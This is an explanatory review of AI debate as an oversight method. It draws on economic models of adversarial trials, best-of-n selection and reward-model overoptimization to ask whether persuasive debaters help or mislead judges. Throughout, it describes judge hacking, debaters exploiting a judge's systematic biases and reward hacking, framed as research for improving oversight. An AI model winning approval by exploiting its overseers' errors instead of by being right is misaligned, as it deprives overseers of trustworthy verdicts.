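# Does optimizing arguments for persuasiveness degrade AI debate as an oversight tool?

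## The question, the debate protocol and how results are measured

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are more capable than whoever checks their work. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, set out the idea. Developers can use the verdict to decide whether to trust an answer, or as the reward when they train the debaters. In both uses, developers can make the debaters better at winning, but it is an open question whether this helps the judge find the truth or helps the debaters mislead the judge.

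### Why a weaker supervisor might use debate

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. RLHF depends on raters being able to tell good outputs from bad ones. When they can't, it will train models to sound truthful without being truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that still work when raters can't make this distinction on their own.

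Human judges are limited by time as well as ability. An AI agent's attempt at a single task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and no developer can pay people to read that much at the speed training requires. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post on debate training at Google DeepMind, therefore expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, which again puts a weaker judge over a stronger system. Debate is meant to help both human and AI judges by giving a second system, as capable as the first, an incentive to find flaws in the first system's answer and point them out.

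### One question, with and without an opponent

The 2018 version of debate is a zero-sum game. Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then the judge reads the exchange and names a winner.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. The question has a right answer if we assume that the judge is an American who has no passport and leaves in ten days. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans toward Bob. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Alice then points out that two weeks is longer than ten days. The judge can check that with a calendar, and Bob has no answer to it, so Alaska wins. The judge never has to compare beaches, temperatures and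 prices, because two strong opponents have picked out the line of argument that decides the matter and followed it to a claim simple enough to check.

In consultancy, the comparison protocol that Michael and colleagues introduced, a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Without Alice, Bob argues for his assigned answer, Bali, by describing the beaches. The judge asks whether anything could prevent the trip, and Bob truthfully mentions that an expedited passport service exists. The judge will choose Bali unless they think to ask how long the service takes.

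Michael and colleagues assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time and give it twice the space per turn, so that the judge reads as much text as in a debate. They meant this to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which one unreliable expert faces one rater. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws a parallel with chatbot users, who are in much the same position when they decide whether to accept an answer. But forcing a model to defend an answer it would never have given can make consultancy look worse than it is. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) prefer "open" consultancy, where the AI defends its own answer.

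Debate takes several forms. Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose what to argue and allow them to agree. Many later experiments assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one. In a third form, common in recent work on training, a proposer gives an answer and a critic attacks it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge casts eight independent votes on each exchange. The proposer's reward is its share of the votes, r, and the critic's is 1 − r.

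### The hope and the worry

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a story consistent with every fact the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs only one fact that does not fit. If the claim holds, the authors expect the game to reach an equilibrium (a state in which neither debater can do better by changing only its own strategy) where both tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

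They support the hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number. The judge cannot count them, but Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob names a wrong half, Alice splits it again, and after a modest number of rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. In general, a judge limited to quick computations can check answers to problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify once somebody supplies them. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class believed to be far larger, which includes perfect play in many board games.

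Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy. It assumes flawless play and a judge who gets the last small step right. Human judges have biases, and AI judges have others. A debater rewarded for a favorable verdict gets the same reward when the verdict is wrong. The 2018 paper has a section headed "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!", which replies only that nobody has a definition of honesty that could be rewarded directly, that rewarding both debaters for seeming honest would invite them to collude, and that ordinary reinforcement learning already produces agents that fool their reward functions. Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, write that on questions that are hard to verify, models may become compelling faster than they become accurate. Judge hacking means winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors rather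 than by being right.

### Two ways for a judge to be weaker

In 2018 few systems could out-argue a person on anything, so Irving and colleagues suggested showing the debaters information that the judge couldn't see. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Researchers have kept the two conditions separate ever since.

Under an information gap, the judge lacks a text that the debaters can read. Michael and colleagues use science-fiction stories and show the judge only short quotations that the debaters choose and software verifies as genuine. Under a reasoning gap, the judge sees the whole problem but reasons less well than the debaters. Elasky and colleagues show the judge both the programming problem and the proposed solution. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) pairs a strong model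 as debater with lay people and weaker models as judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tests tasks with each kind of gap.

The type of gap between debater and judge affects how the debater persuades. With an information gap, a debater can win by producing a certified quotation, which the judge can rely on without much thought. With a reasoning gap, the debater often has no such evidence to produce, and the judge must decide whether an argument is sound. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked of the early successes, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?" In the tests he was discussing, the debaters' advantage was knowledge, but he noted that it may be something else for tasks that need reasoning.

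### What the experiments measure

Persuasiveness is how often a debater wins, whatever the truth. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, define it through the win rate. Over N questions, debater 1 defends answer a₁ against debater 2, and

win rate of debater 1 = (number of questions on which the judge picks a₁) / N.

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the debaters then swap sides and the experimenters average the two results. To compare many debaters at once they fit Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use. If the ratings are E₁ and E₂, the predicted win rate of debater 1 is

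1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate, a lead of 100 points predicts 64%, and a lead of 200 predicts 76%. Neither measure requires knowing the right answers, so developers could still use both on questions that nobody can check.

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the truth, so measuring it requires knowing the right answers. When one side argues for the true answer and the other for a false one, judge accuracy is the win rate of the side with the true answer. When the judge accepts or rejects a single answer, accuracy can be misleading. If 90% of a proposer's answers are correct, a judge who accepts everything scores 90% without detecting any errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use the Matthews correlation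 coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth.

Proposer accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, regardless of the judge's verdict. It is arguably the measure that matters for training, because developers who train with debate may not run debates afterward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment, and they would accept a critic that lies as long as that answer is correct.

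The two kinds of accuracy can move in opposite directions. Here are invented figures for 100 questions, before and after a round of training that teaches the proposer to solve more problems and the critic to attack every answer harshly.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers from the proposer | 60 | 80 |
| Correct answers the judge accepts | 50 of 60 | 40 of 80 |
| Wrong answers the judge rejects | 30 of 40 | 19 of 20 |
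| Proposer accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Judge accuracy | 80% | 59% |

The judge has become much worse, since the critic now persuades it to reject half the correct answers. But it accepts only 5% of wrong answers, compared with 50% of correct ones, so the proposer still gets more reward for being right, and training keeps pushing it towards correct answers. The research update *RL on Debate Games* (Wells et al., 2026) reports this pattern in practice. Measuring only the judge would have made such a run look like a failure, and the hacking would have gone unnoticed if only the proposer had been measured.

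### Three things "more persuasive" can mean

Developers have two main ways to raise a debater's win rate, best-of-n and training. In best-of-n, the model writes n candidate arguments or answers, the judge or a stand-in for the judge scores them, and the debater uses the highest-scoring one. Training changes the model itself, usually through self-play, in which one model argues both sides and learns from the results of both. Training can change the debater's behavior more, because best-of-n only selects among things the model was already fairly likely to write, while reinforcement learning can gradually produce behavior that the original model almost never showed.

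With either method, a higher win rate against last month's debater is compatible with three quite different changes.

A model that gets better at finding evidence and spotting errors can use that skill to defend either answer, so both sides may have improved equally. Judge accuracy then depends on whether the skill helps the side with the correct answer more. Khan and colleagues measure this by giving each debater one Elo rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. If the first rating is 100 points higher, the Elo formula predicts that the judge will be 64% accurate when the model debates a copy of itself. If both ratings then rise by 150 points, the model will easily beat its old opponents, but the predicted accuracy will still be 64%. Accuracy rises only if the rating for correct answers grows faster than the rating for incorrect ones, and it falls if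 the rating for correct answers grows more slowly.

Or one side may have improved more than the other. Irving and colleagues warn that debate needs roughly matched opponents, since a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't expose. In self-play, both debaters are the same model and so have the same raw ability, but their roles can still give one an advantage. For example, a critic that speaks last can adapt to an answer the proposer can no longer change. Consultancy is the extreme case of this imbalance because it has no opponent.

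The remaining possibility is that one or both sides have learned the judge's weaknesses, such as a preference for long answers, confident wording or whoever speaks last. These preferences help a dishonest debater as much as an honest one. Verdicts drift toward chance if both sides exploit them equally, and toward one side if only that side does.

One experiment may contain all of these changes, but we can learn little about one from evidence about another. Even if well-matched, skilled debaters inform a judge, a critic trained against that judge for thousands of steps may still learn to exploit it. Such exploitation would not show that skill in argument is harmful.

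### Why courts are a natural comparison

Legal systems have long relied on advocates whose job is to win. In adversarial procedure, which common-law countries such as the United States and Britain favor, the opposing parties gather and present the evidence, and a largely passive judge or jury decides the case on that basis. In inquisitorial procedure, associated with civil-law countries such as France and Italy, a judge leads the inquiry, sets the order of evidence and often questions the witnesses. According to UNODC's *Adversarial versus inquisitorial legal systems* (2018), the adversarial model rests on the assumption that competition is the best way to the truth. Debate rests on the same assumption. The inquisitorial model depends less on the lawyers' skill and resources, according to Duke University's *Pathways to Justice* (2025). Hardly any country uses either model in pure form. Parisi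 (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, treats the choice as a continuous scale of how much weight the judge's independent findings carry.

OpenAI's 2018 summary for general readers, *AI safety via debate*, likens the debaters to expert witnesses before a jury, and the paper itself says that knowing when legal argument reaches the truth would help in designing debates. Like the judge in an AI debate, jurors must choose between specialists whose work they could not do. Courts also provide many real cases in which one side had the better advocate, which laboratories rarely can. Self-play is supposed to remove this difference in skill from AI debate. Lawyers also have to argue their client's side, whereas in the 2018 design Alice is free to agree with Bob about Bali if she thinks he is right.

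## Economic models of trials argued by advocates

A debater trained to win has the same incentive as a lawyer to leave out whatever hurts its case. Since the 1980s, economists have built mathematical models of trials to find when a judge who hears only from such advocates can still reach the right decision. In most of these models, advocates can hide evidence but can't forge it, so the decision depends heavily on what the judge infers from missing evidence.

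### Skeptical judges, opponents and silence

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied a decision maker who depends on verifiable information from people with a stake in the outcome. Suppose a product has a quality grade from 1 to 10, and the seller can prove that it meets any standard up to its grade. A skeptical buyer assumes that a seller who proves nothing has a poor product, so a seller with a grade 10 product will prove it. The buyer can then infer that any seller who doesn't prove a 10 has at most a 9, so a seller with a 9 proves that too, and so on down the scale. The buyer can learn the grade from the seller alone, but only by knowing what the seller could have proved and what the seller wants the buyer to believe. A naive buyer who hears that the product meets standard 4 doesn't infer that it fails standard 5.

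A rival who knows the grade and can prove it will tell the naive buyer about standard 5. Milgrom and Roberts show that when the parties' interests are opposed enough, competition can make up for a judge's lack of both knowledge and skepticism, because whenever the judge is about to decide wrongly, one party gains by producing the fact that corrects the mistake. But competition is not enough in general, since two sellers whose products share a defect will both keep quiet about it.

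Irving and colleagues reason the same way about debate. They hope that a liar's opponent needs only one fact that doesn't fit the lie, but the opponent must know that fact and be able to prove it to the judge.

Advocates often offer no proof, either because they found none or because they found something damaging and hid it. Shin (1997), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, asked what an arbitrator should infer from this silence. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. A company and a customer are equally likely to be in the right. The company's lawyers find conclusive proof of who is right 80% of the time and the customer's lawyers 40% of the time, and each side shows its proof only if the proof helps its case.

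If neither side shows anything, either the company is right but its lawyers found nothing (half of 20%, or 10% of all cases), or the customer is right but the customer's lawyers found nothing (half of 60%, or 30%). The customer is three times as likely to be right, so the arbitrator should rule against the company, even though it is the better-informed side. This rule gives the correct result in every case where the customer is right and in 80% of the cases where the company is right, for an overall accuracy of 90%. A neutral investigator who finds proof 60% of the time, the average of the two sides, and otherwise guesses will be right 80% of the time.

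Shin proves that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from increasing returns to a party's information. In the example, raising the company's success rate from 80% to 90% lifts the arbitrator's accuracy to 95%, while raising the customer's from 40% to 50% does not change it. The whole advantage depends on the arbitrator reading silence correctly. An arbitrator who tosses a coin when both sides are silent is right only 80% of the time, no better than the neutral investigator. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) found that laboratory subjects did not make Shin's inference from silence.

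### Who will do the searching

Shin takes each side's information as given. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask how to get people to look for information when nobody can watch them work. They argue that two advocates can be cheaper to motivate than one neutral investigator, because when a single investigator finds evidence on both sides, the findings cancel out.

In an invented example of the problem, a firm can expand a project, close it or leave it alone. Searching for reasons to expand costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time, and so does searching for reasons to close. If both searches succeed, the reasons cancel out and the firm leaves the project alone. The firm can pay a bonus only when it expands or closes the project, because a bonus for leaving the project alone would reward an investigator who did nothing.

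A neutral investigator who makes one search earns the bonus 40% of the time. Making both searches raises this only to 48%, because finding both kinds of reasons earns nothing. Each search costs 1, so the bonus must be at least 12.5 for the extra 8 percentage points to cover the second search. The firm then expects to pay 6 for work that costs 2. If the firm instead hires two advocates and pays each a bonus only when their side prevails, each wins 24% of the time. A bonus of about 4.2 is then enough, and the firm expects to pay only 2 in total. If searches succeeded half the time or more, no bonus would persuade the neutral investigator to make both.

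This argument for advocates is weaker if an employer can observe effort. If a developer can instruct a neutral AI investigator to spend equal computation on each side, and can check that it did, the developer arguably doesn't need a debate.

In *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2008), an adviser who disagrees more with the decision maker works harder to gather information but reveals less of it. In this model, the decision maker should still choose an adviser with at least some difference of opinion.

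### A jury that takes selected evidence at face value

*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) models a jury that starts out biased toward one side and treats the evidence as a random sample, although each side has selected what to show. In this model, the jury still reaches the decision it would reach with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, explains Froeb and Kobayashi's model with a coin. The strength of the plaintiff's case is the probability p that the coin lands heads. The litigants know p, but the jury does not. Each side pays for every flip, and the plaintiff shows the jury only heads, while the defendant shows only tails. Froeb and Kobayashi worked through numerical examples, but a simplified version shows why the model produces the right result.

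Let H and T be the numbers of heads and tails shown, let the jury's estimate be H/(H+T), and let c be the cost of a flip as a share of the amount at stake. If p is 75%, a head takes 1⅓ flips on average and a tail takes 4, so the defendant pays three times as much for each piece of evidence. Each side keeps buying until one more piece would cost more than it gains:

T/(H+T)² = c/p for the plaintiff, and H/(H+T)² = c/(1−p) for the defendant.

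Dividing one equation by the other gives H/T = p/(1−p). If p is 75%, the jury sees three heads for every tail and estimates p correctly. The jury's initial bias acts like a few extra heads or tails. The side the bias favors presents fewer of its own, so the final mix is the same.

This result holds only if both sides pay the same for a flip. If the plaintiff's flips cost half as much as the defendant's, the jury sees six heads per tail and estimates 86%. If both sides' costs fall by half, the jury sees twice as much evidence, still in the right proportion.

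Whether competition corrects a jury's bias also depends on the kind of bias. Farmer and Pecorino, whose result Botelho reports, replaced the initial leaning with a bias that multiplies the weight of one side's evidence. They also let the scale of the evidence affect how the jury perceives it. Under some conditions, competition then made the jury's bias worse. In the simplified version, a jury that counts every head twice still sees three heads per tail, but it treats them as six and estimates 86%. Competition can therefore correct a judge's initial leaning, but it may not help if the judge consistently overrates one kind of argument.

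A jury may also learn to discount what it hears. Botelho's model lets the court choose how much weight to give each litigant or a court-appointed expert. Botelho argues that once courts compensate for selective reporting, a litigant may do better by volunteering some unfavorable evidence.

### Unequal search

Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared two ways of turning evidence into an estimate. The adversarial court averages each side's most favorable piece of evidence, while the inquisitorial court averages a random sample. The parties have better information, but the inquisitor is neutral, and they found that neither procedure is always better.

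Suppose the true amount of damages is θ, in millions of dollars, and each piece of evidence is a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between θ−1 and θ+1. The plaintiff draws n pieces and submits the highest, and the defendant draws m pieces and submits the lowest. By a standard formula, which Rohde (2007) gives, the highest of n such draws lies on average n/(n+1) of the way up the interval. The plaintiff's number is therefore too high by (n−1)/(n+1) on average, and the defendant's is too low by (m−1)/(m+1). The court's halfway point is off by

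½[(n−1)/(n+1) − (m−1)/(m+1)].

If each side takes four draws, the two exaggerations cancel out. If the plaintiff takes 16 draws and the defendant takes four, the estimate is too high by about 0.14, or $140,000.

The average error leaves out how much any single estimate varies by chance, so the table gives the typical error (the root mean square) for three courts. The naive adversarial court takes the halfway point. The informed adversarial court knows n and m and corrects for them. The neutral court averages a random sample as large as both sides' draws combined.

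| Draws, plaintiff v. defendant | Average tilt of the naive court | Error, naive court | Error, informed court | Error, neutral court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 v. 4 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 10 v. 10 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 16 v. 16 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 16 v. 4 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 64 v. 4 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

When both sides search harder, the adversarial court improves quickly and overtakes the neutral one, because the evidence has firm limits and the extremes of a large sample fall very close to them. If the evidence instead follows a bell curve, which has no such limits, the neutral average is much more accurate. With ten draws a side, the midpoint between the two sides' most extreme pieces has a typical error of 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.22 for the average of 20 random pieces.

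When only the plaintiff searches harder, going from 4 draws to 16, the naive court's typical error stays about the same, but its mistakes now tend to favor the plaintiff. When the plaintiff takes 64 draws, the court does worse than it did at 4.

A court that knows n and m can make a much more accurate estimate. For 16 against 4, it subtracts 15/17 from the plaintiff's number and adds 3/5 to the defendant's to remove the bias. It then puts about 90% of the weight on the plaintiff's number, because the highest of 16 draws is more predictable than the lowest of 4. Its error is 0.11, slightly below what it would get from 10 draws against 10, so unequal search does harm in this example only when the court doesn't know about it. As in Shin's model, a judge who understands the imbalance can learn more from one very thorough advocate and one weak one than from two average ones.

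To correct for selection, a judge also has to know how the evidence is distributed, as well as how many draws each side took. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) studies a decision maker who sees only the highest of k observations and knows k. With bell-curve noise, a larger k makes the observation more informative, because the highest of many draws varies less than a single draw does. With exponential noise, where extreme values are more common, the highest of many draws varies more, so selection makes the observation less informative. If k grows without limit, the decision maker learns the truth when the noise is bell-shaped or has an upper bound. Best-of-n complicates the correction because it picks the argument the judge scores highest, which may not be the one with the most favorable evidence.

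In real litigation, one side can often search for more evidence because it has more money. Demougin and Deffains (2008) found in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at lower social cost than the inquisitorial procedure. But each side's wealth limits how much it can investigate, which can create large inequalities. The inquisitorial procedure may be better overall because it lets the state control all spending on investigation.

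### Exaggeration and cross-examination

In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2011), the parties can distort evidence at a cost. Exaggerating by d costs κd², so a small exaggeration costs almost nothing and a large one is expensive. Parties exaggerate until the next dollar claimed costs as much as it brings in. When only one party has to testify, the judge's award rises by a dollar for each dollar claimed, so the party exaggerates by 1/(2κ). When both have to testify, the judge averages their claims, so each extra dollar claimed moves the award by only 50 cents and each party exaggerates half as much, by 1/(4κ).

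For example, let true damages be $100,000 and let κ be 0.05 when amounts are in thousands. A plaintiff who testifies alone claims $110,000, and the judge, who expects the exaggeration, subtracts $10,000. If both sides testify, the plaintiff claims $105,000, the defendant claims $95,000, and the average is correct. The plaintiff then exaggerates half as much as when testifying alone, and total spending on distortion also falls by half.

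The judge gets the right answer in both cases, so skill at distortion wastes money without misleading anyone, but this requires the judge to know κ. Suppose both parties testify and the plaintiff's κ is half what the judge believes. The plaintiff then claims $110,000, and a judge who makes the usual correction awards $102,500. The judge can tell that something is wrong because the corrected claims no longer agree, but can't tell which party is responsible.

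Emons and Fluet also compare an adversarial system, where the parties decide whether to testify, with an inquisitorial one, where the judge decides whom to hear. In the adversarial system, the two parties never both testify. The plaintiff testifies when true damages are well above what the judge already expects, the defendant when they are well below, and neither when they are close. The inquisitorial system does better when the judge cares very little or very much about accuracy, and the adversarial system does better in between. But if distortion is easy and testifying takes few resources, the inquisitorial system can do better however much the judge cares about accuracy, because the judge can make both sides testify, which restrains their exaggeration.

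An opponent can also cross-examine, questioning the other side's evidence without offering any of their own. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, found that cross-examination without safeguards makes verdicts less accurate, even when the judge is perfectly rational. This contrasts with the view of the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth."

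In their model, the plaintiff shows a favorable piece of evidence and may be hiding a second, conclusive one. A defendant who hasn't found the second piece can ask questions designed to suggest that the plaintiff is hiding something. The plaintiff answers truthfully, but the defendant's lawyer chooses what to ask and when to stop. To make as many plaintiffs as possible fail, the lawyer broadens the questions until failing them is only just damaging enough to change the verdict. The judge then considers a plaintiff who fails equally likely to be right or wrong, so the questioning replaces some wrongful wins for the plaintiff with an equal number for the defendant and makes verdicts no more accurate.

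Accuracy then falls because both sides investigate less. The plaintiff has less reason to look for evidence, since even honest evidence may fail under questioning, and the defendant can ask questions instead of looking for counterevidence.

The remedy is redirect examination, in which the plaintiff's lawyer asks the follow-up questions the opponent avoided. In Fluet and Lanzi's main numerical example, a court with direct access to all the evidence would be right 85% of the time.

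| | No questioning | Cross-examination only | Cross-examination and redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |
| Honest plaintiffs who fail | – | 44% | 5% |
| Deceptive plaintiffs who fail | – | 85% | 55% |
| Chance that the plaintiff finds the evidence | 86% | 79% | 84% |
| Chance that the defendant finds the evidence | 50% | 31% | 41% |

Redirect lets more deceptive plaintiffs escape, but it protects many more honest ones. A neutral judge who asked the questions would get the same results. The improvement over no questioning is small and not guaranteed. When Fluet and Lanzi changed which questions were feasible, accuracy with redirect was 76.0%, slightly lower than with no questioning. A debate in which the critic speaks last and the proposer can't reply resembles cross-examination without redirect.

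### What the models predict for more skilled advocates

If both sides improve equally at finding real evidence, these models mostly predict that accuracy will rise or stay the same. A judge who knows how much the sides distort evidence still gets the right answer if both improve equally at distorting it, but at a higher cost.

If only one side improves, the prediction depends on the judge. A jury that takes evidence at face value shifts toward the stronger side, while a judge who knows how much stronger that side is can discount its claims and may end up better informed than before. AI developers can easily tell the judge about some of these differences, since they choose n when they use best-of-n, but the skill a debater has gained through training is harder to quantify.

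Both predictions depend on the judge being able to recognize the value of evidence once somebody shows it. That is plausible under an information gap but much less so under a reasoning gap, where the dispute is over what the evidence means.

*Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) comes closest to modeling a reasoning gap. It considers cases such as merger trials, where each side's economist predicts how prices will change and the court must choose between predictions it could not have made itself. If the court can tell without error which side's interpretation fits the evidence better, both sides will propose the best-fitting one, because if either exaggerated, the other could win with a more credible interpretation.

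A court that makes mistakes gives the advocates room to exaggerate. If L₁ and L₂ measure how well the plaintiff's and defendant's interpretations fit the evidence, the plaintiff wins with probability

L₁^λ / (L₁^λ + L₂^λ),

where λ measures how discerning the court is. An interpretation that fits three times as well wins 90% of the time when λ is 2, 75% when λ is 1, and 50% when λ is 0. Because the worse interpretation sometimes wins, each side gives up some credibility in exchange for a larger award if it does win. When exaggeration costs one side less credibility than the other, the verdicts become biased toward the side with the more extreme and less likely interpretation. The bias shrinks as the court becomes more discerning or the amount of evidence grows.

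But this court's mistakes are random, so neither advocate can predict them or learn a style of argument that triggers them. Judge hacking exploits systematic mistakes. The only comparable mistake in these models is the jury's double counting of one side's evidence, and the advocates in that model cannot find out what else the jury would overrate.

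## What choosing the most persuasive argument does to a judged contest

An AI debater can discover what its judge overrates by trying many arguments and seeing which ones score well. Best-of-n, the most basic way to do this, is simple enough that one can work out mathematically when it helps the side with the true answer and when it helps the other side.

### How best-of-n picks an argument

Suppose a model has written N candidate arguments and the judge's scores rank them from 1 (the worst) to N (the best). Best-of-n draws n candidates at random, allowing repeats, and keeps the highest-ranked one. All n draws rank r or lower with probability (r/N)^n, and all of them rank below r with probability ((r−1)/N)^n. The difference is the chance that r is the highest rank drawn:

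P(best-of-n picks rank r) = (r/N)^n − ((r−1)/N)^n.

With a pool of 50 and n = 10, the top candidate is chosen 18% of the time, one of the top five 65% of the time, and one from the bottom half about once in 1,000 times. Gould and colleagues, at the research group Arcadia Alignment, use this formula to calculate the effect of different values of n from a single pool, without generating new text for each.

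Researchers usually measure how far optimization has moved a model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original. For each output of the new model, take the logarithm of how many times likelier that output has become, then average. If an argument beats a fraction u of the candidates, best-of-n makes it n·u^(n−1) times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this over the arguments that best-of-n picks gives

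KL = ln n − (n−1)/n.

The distance is 0.19 for n = 2, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. It grows slowly because each doubling of n eventually adds only about 0.69. Since u can't exceed 1, best-of-n never makes any argument more than n times as likely as it was before selection.

### When the judge's score stops tracking quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Buying enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model (a model that predicts human ratings) with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices, then optimized answers against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one.

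The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under best-of-n follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α describes how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly overoptimization sets in. They chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to 60,000. It implies that the true score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at n = 16, for example, all of the improvement would be gone by about n = 4,200.

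Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Making the answering model larger had less effect than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion one, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating from this, because neither model was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model to supply the true scores. It proposes a new law that accounts for how much preference data the imitators were trained on, and this law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's results.

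Random errors in scoring would not by themselves produce the fall. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. An answer that scores s points above average is then, on average,

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

points better than average. If quality and error vary equally, half of every extra point is real. Selection is less effective than it looks, but it never makes answers worse. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to rules that hold for ordinary answers and fail for extreme ones. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and strong selection will then favor very long answers.

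An invented example shows the same rise and fall. A model's answers are correct 40% of the time and wrong in a way the judge notices 59% of the time. The remaining 1% are wrong but contain a trick that the judge rates above everything else, so a test on ordinary answers would find the judge 99% accurate. Best-of-n returns a correct answer when it draws at least one correct answer and no trick, which has probability 0.99^n − 0.59^n. This probability is 40% for n = 1, 91% for n = 8, 85% for n = 16 and 37% for n = 100. Over the same range, the share of selected answers that satisfy the judge rises from 41% to nearly 100%.

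In these examples nobody argues against the selected answer, so they resemble consultancy more than debate.

### Two sides searching at once

In a debate, the opponent searches too. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. The judge gives each argument a score and picks the side with the higher one. Scores follow a bell curve on both sides, and the average for the true side is 0.5 higher. The true side submits its best of n arguments and the false side its best of m. The spread (standard deviation) is 1 for the true side and s for the false side. The true side then wins with probability

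∫ n φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) Φ((x + 0.5)/s)^m dx,

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the share of it that lies below x. The table gives the true side's win rate, and so judge accuracy.

| Arguments tried by each searching side | Both search, equal spreads | Both search, false side's spread is 1.3 | Only the false side searches, equal spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 62% | 64% |
| 4 | 69% | 57% | 33% |
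| 16 | 75% | 49% | 13% |
| 64 | 79% | 40% | 5% |

These figures come from evaluating the integral numerically. A common approximation treats the best scores as bell-shaped too. For n = 16, it gives 74% instead of 75% in the first column and matches the other two figures after rounding.

When the spreads are equal, choosing the most persuasive of 16 arguments raises each side's score by 1.77 on average, so the true side keeps its lead of 0.5. It also wins more debates with that lead, because the score of the best of 16 arguments varies much less than the score of a single argument, with a spread of 0.54 instead of 1. If the false side's spread is 1.3, however, the same search raises its score by 2.30, which is 0.53 more than the true side gains and enough to erase the lead. Knowing which side's typical argument is better therefore doesn't tell us which side will gain more from search.

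There are reasons to expect a wide spread on either side. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical study, suggests that a losing debater may deliberately complicate the debate to make the outcome more variable. The true side may have a decisive argument that is hard to find. In one example from Gould and colleagues, a critic attacked an incorrect program. When the critic failed to find an input that broke the program, the judge put the program's chance of being correct at 59%. When another attempt found such an input, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

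The successful critique also contains a mistake. The program is supposed to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. The critic chose a network of three points in a row, with the walk starting in the middle. The walk takes one step to reach one end and an average of four more to reach the other, so the answer is 5. The program returns 6, but the critic told the judge that the correct answer was 4. The program does fail on this case, so the verdict was right, but a wrong calculation evidently convinced the judge.

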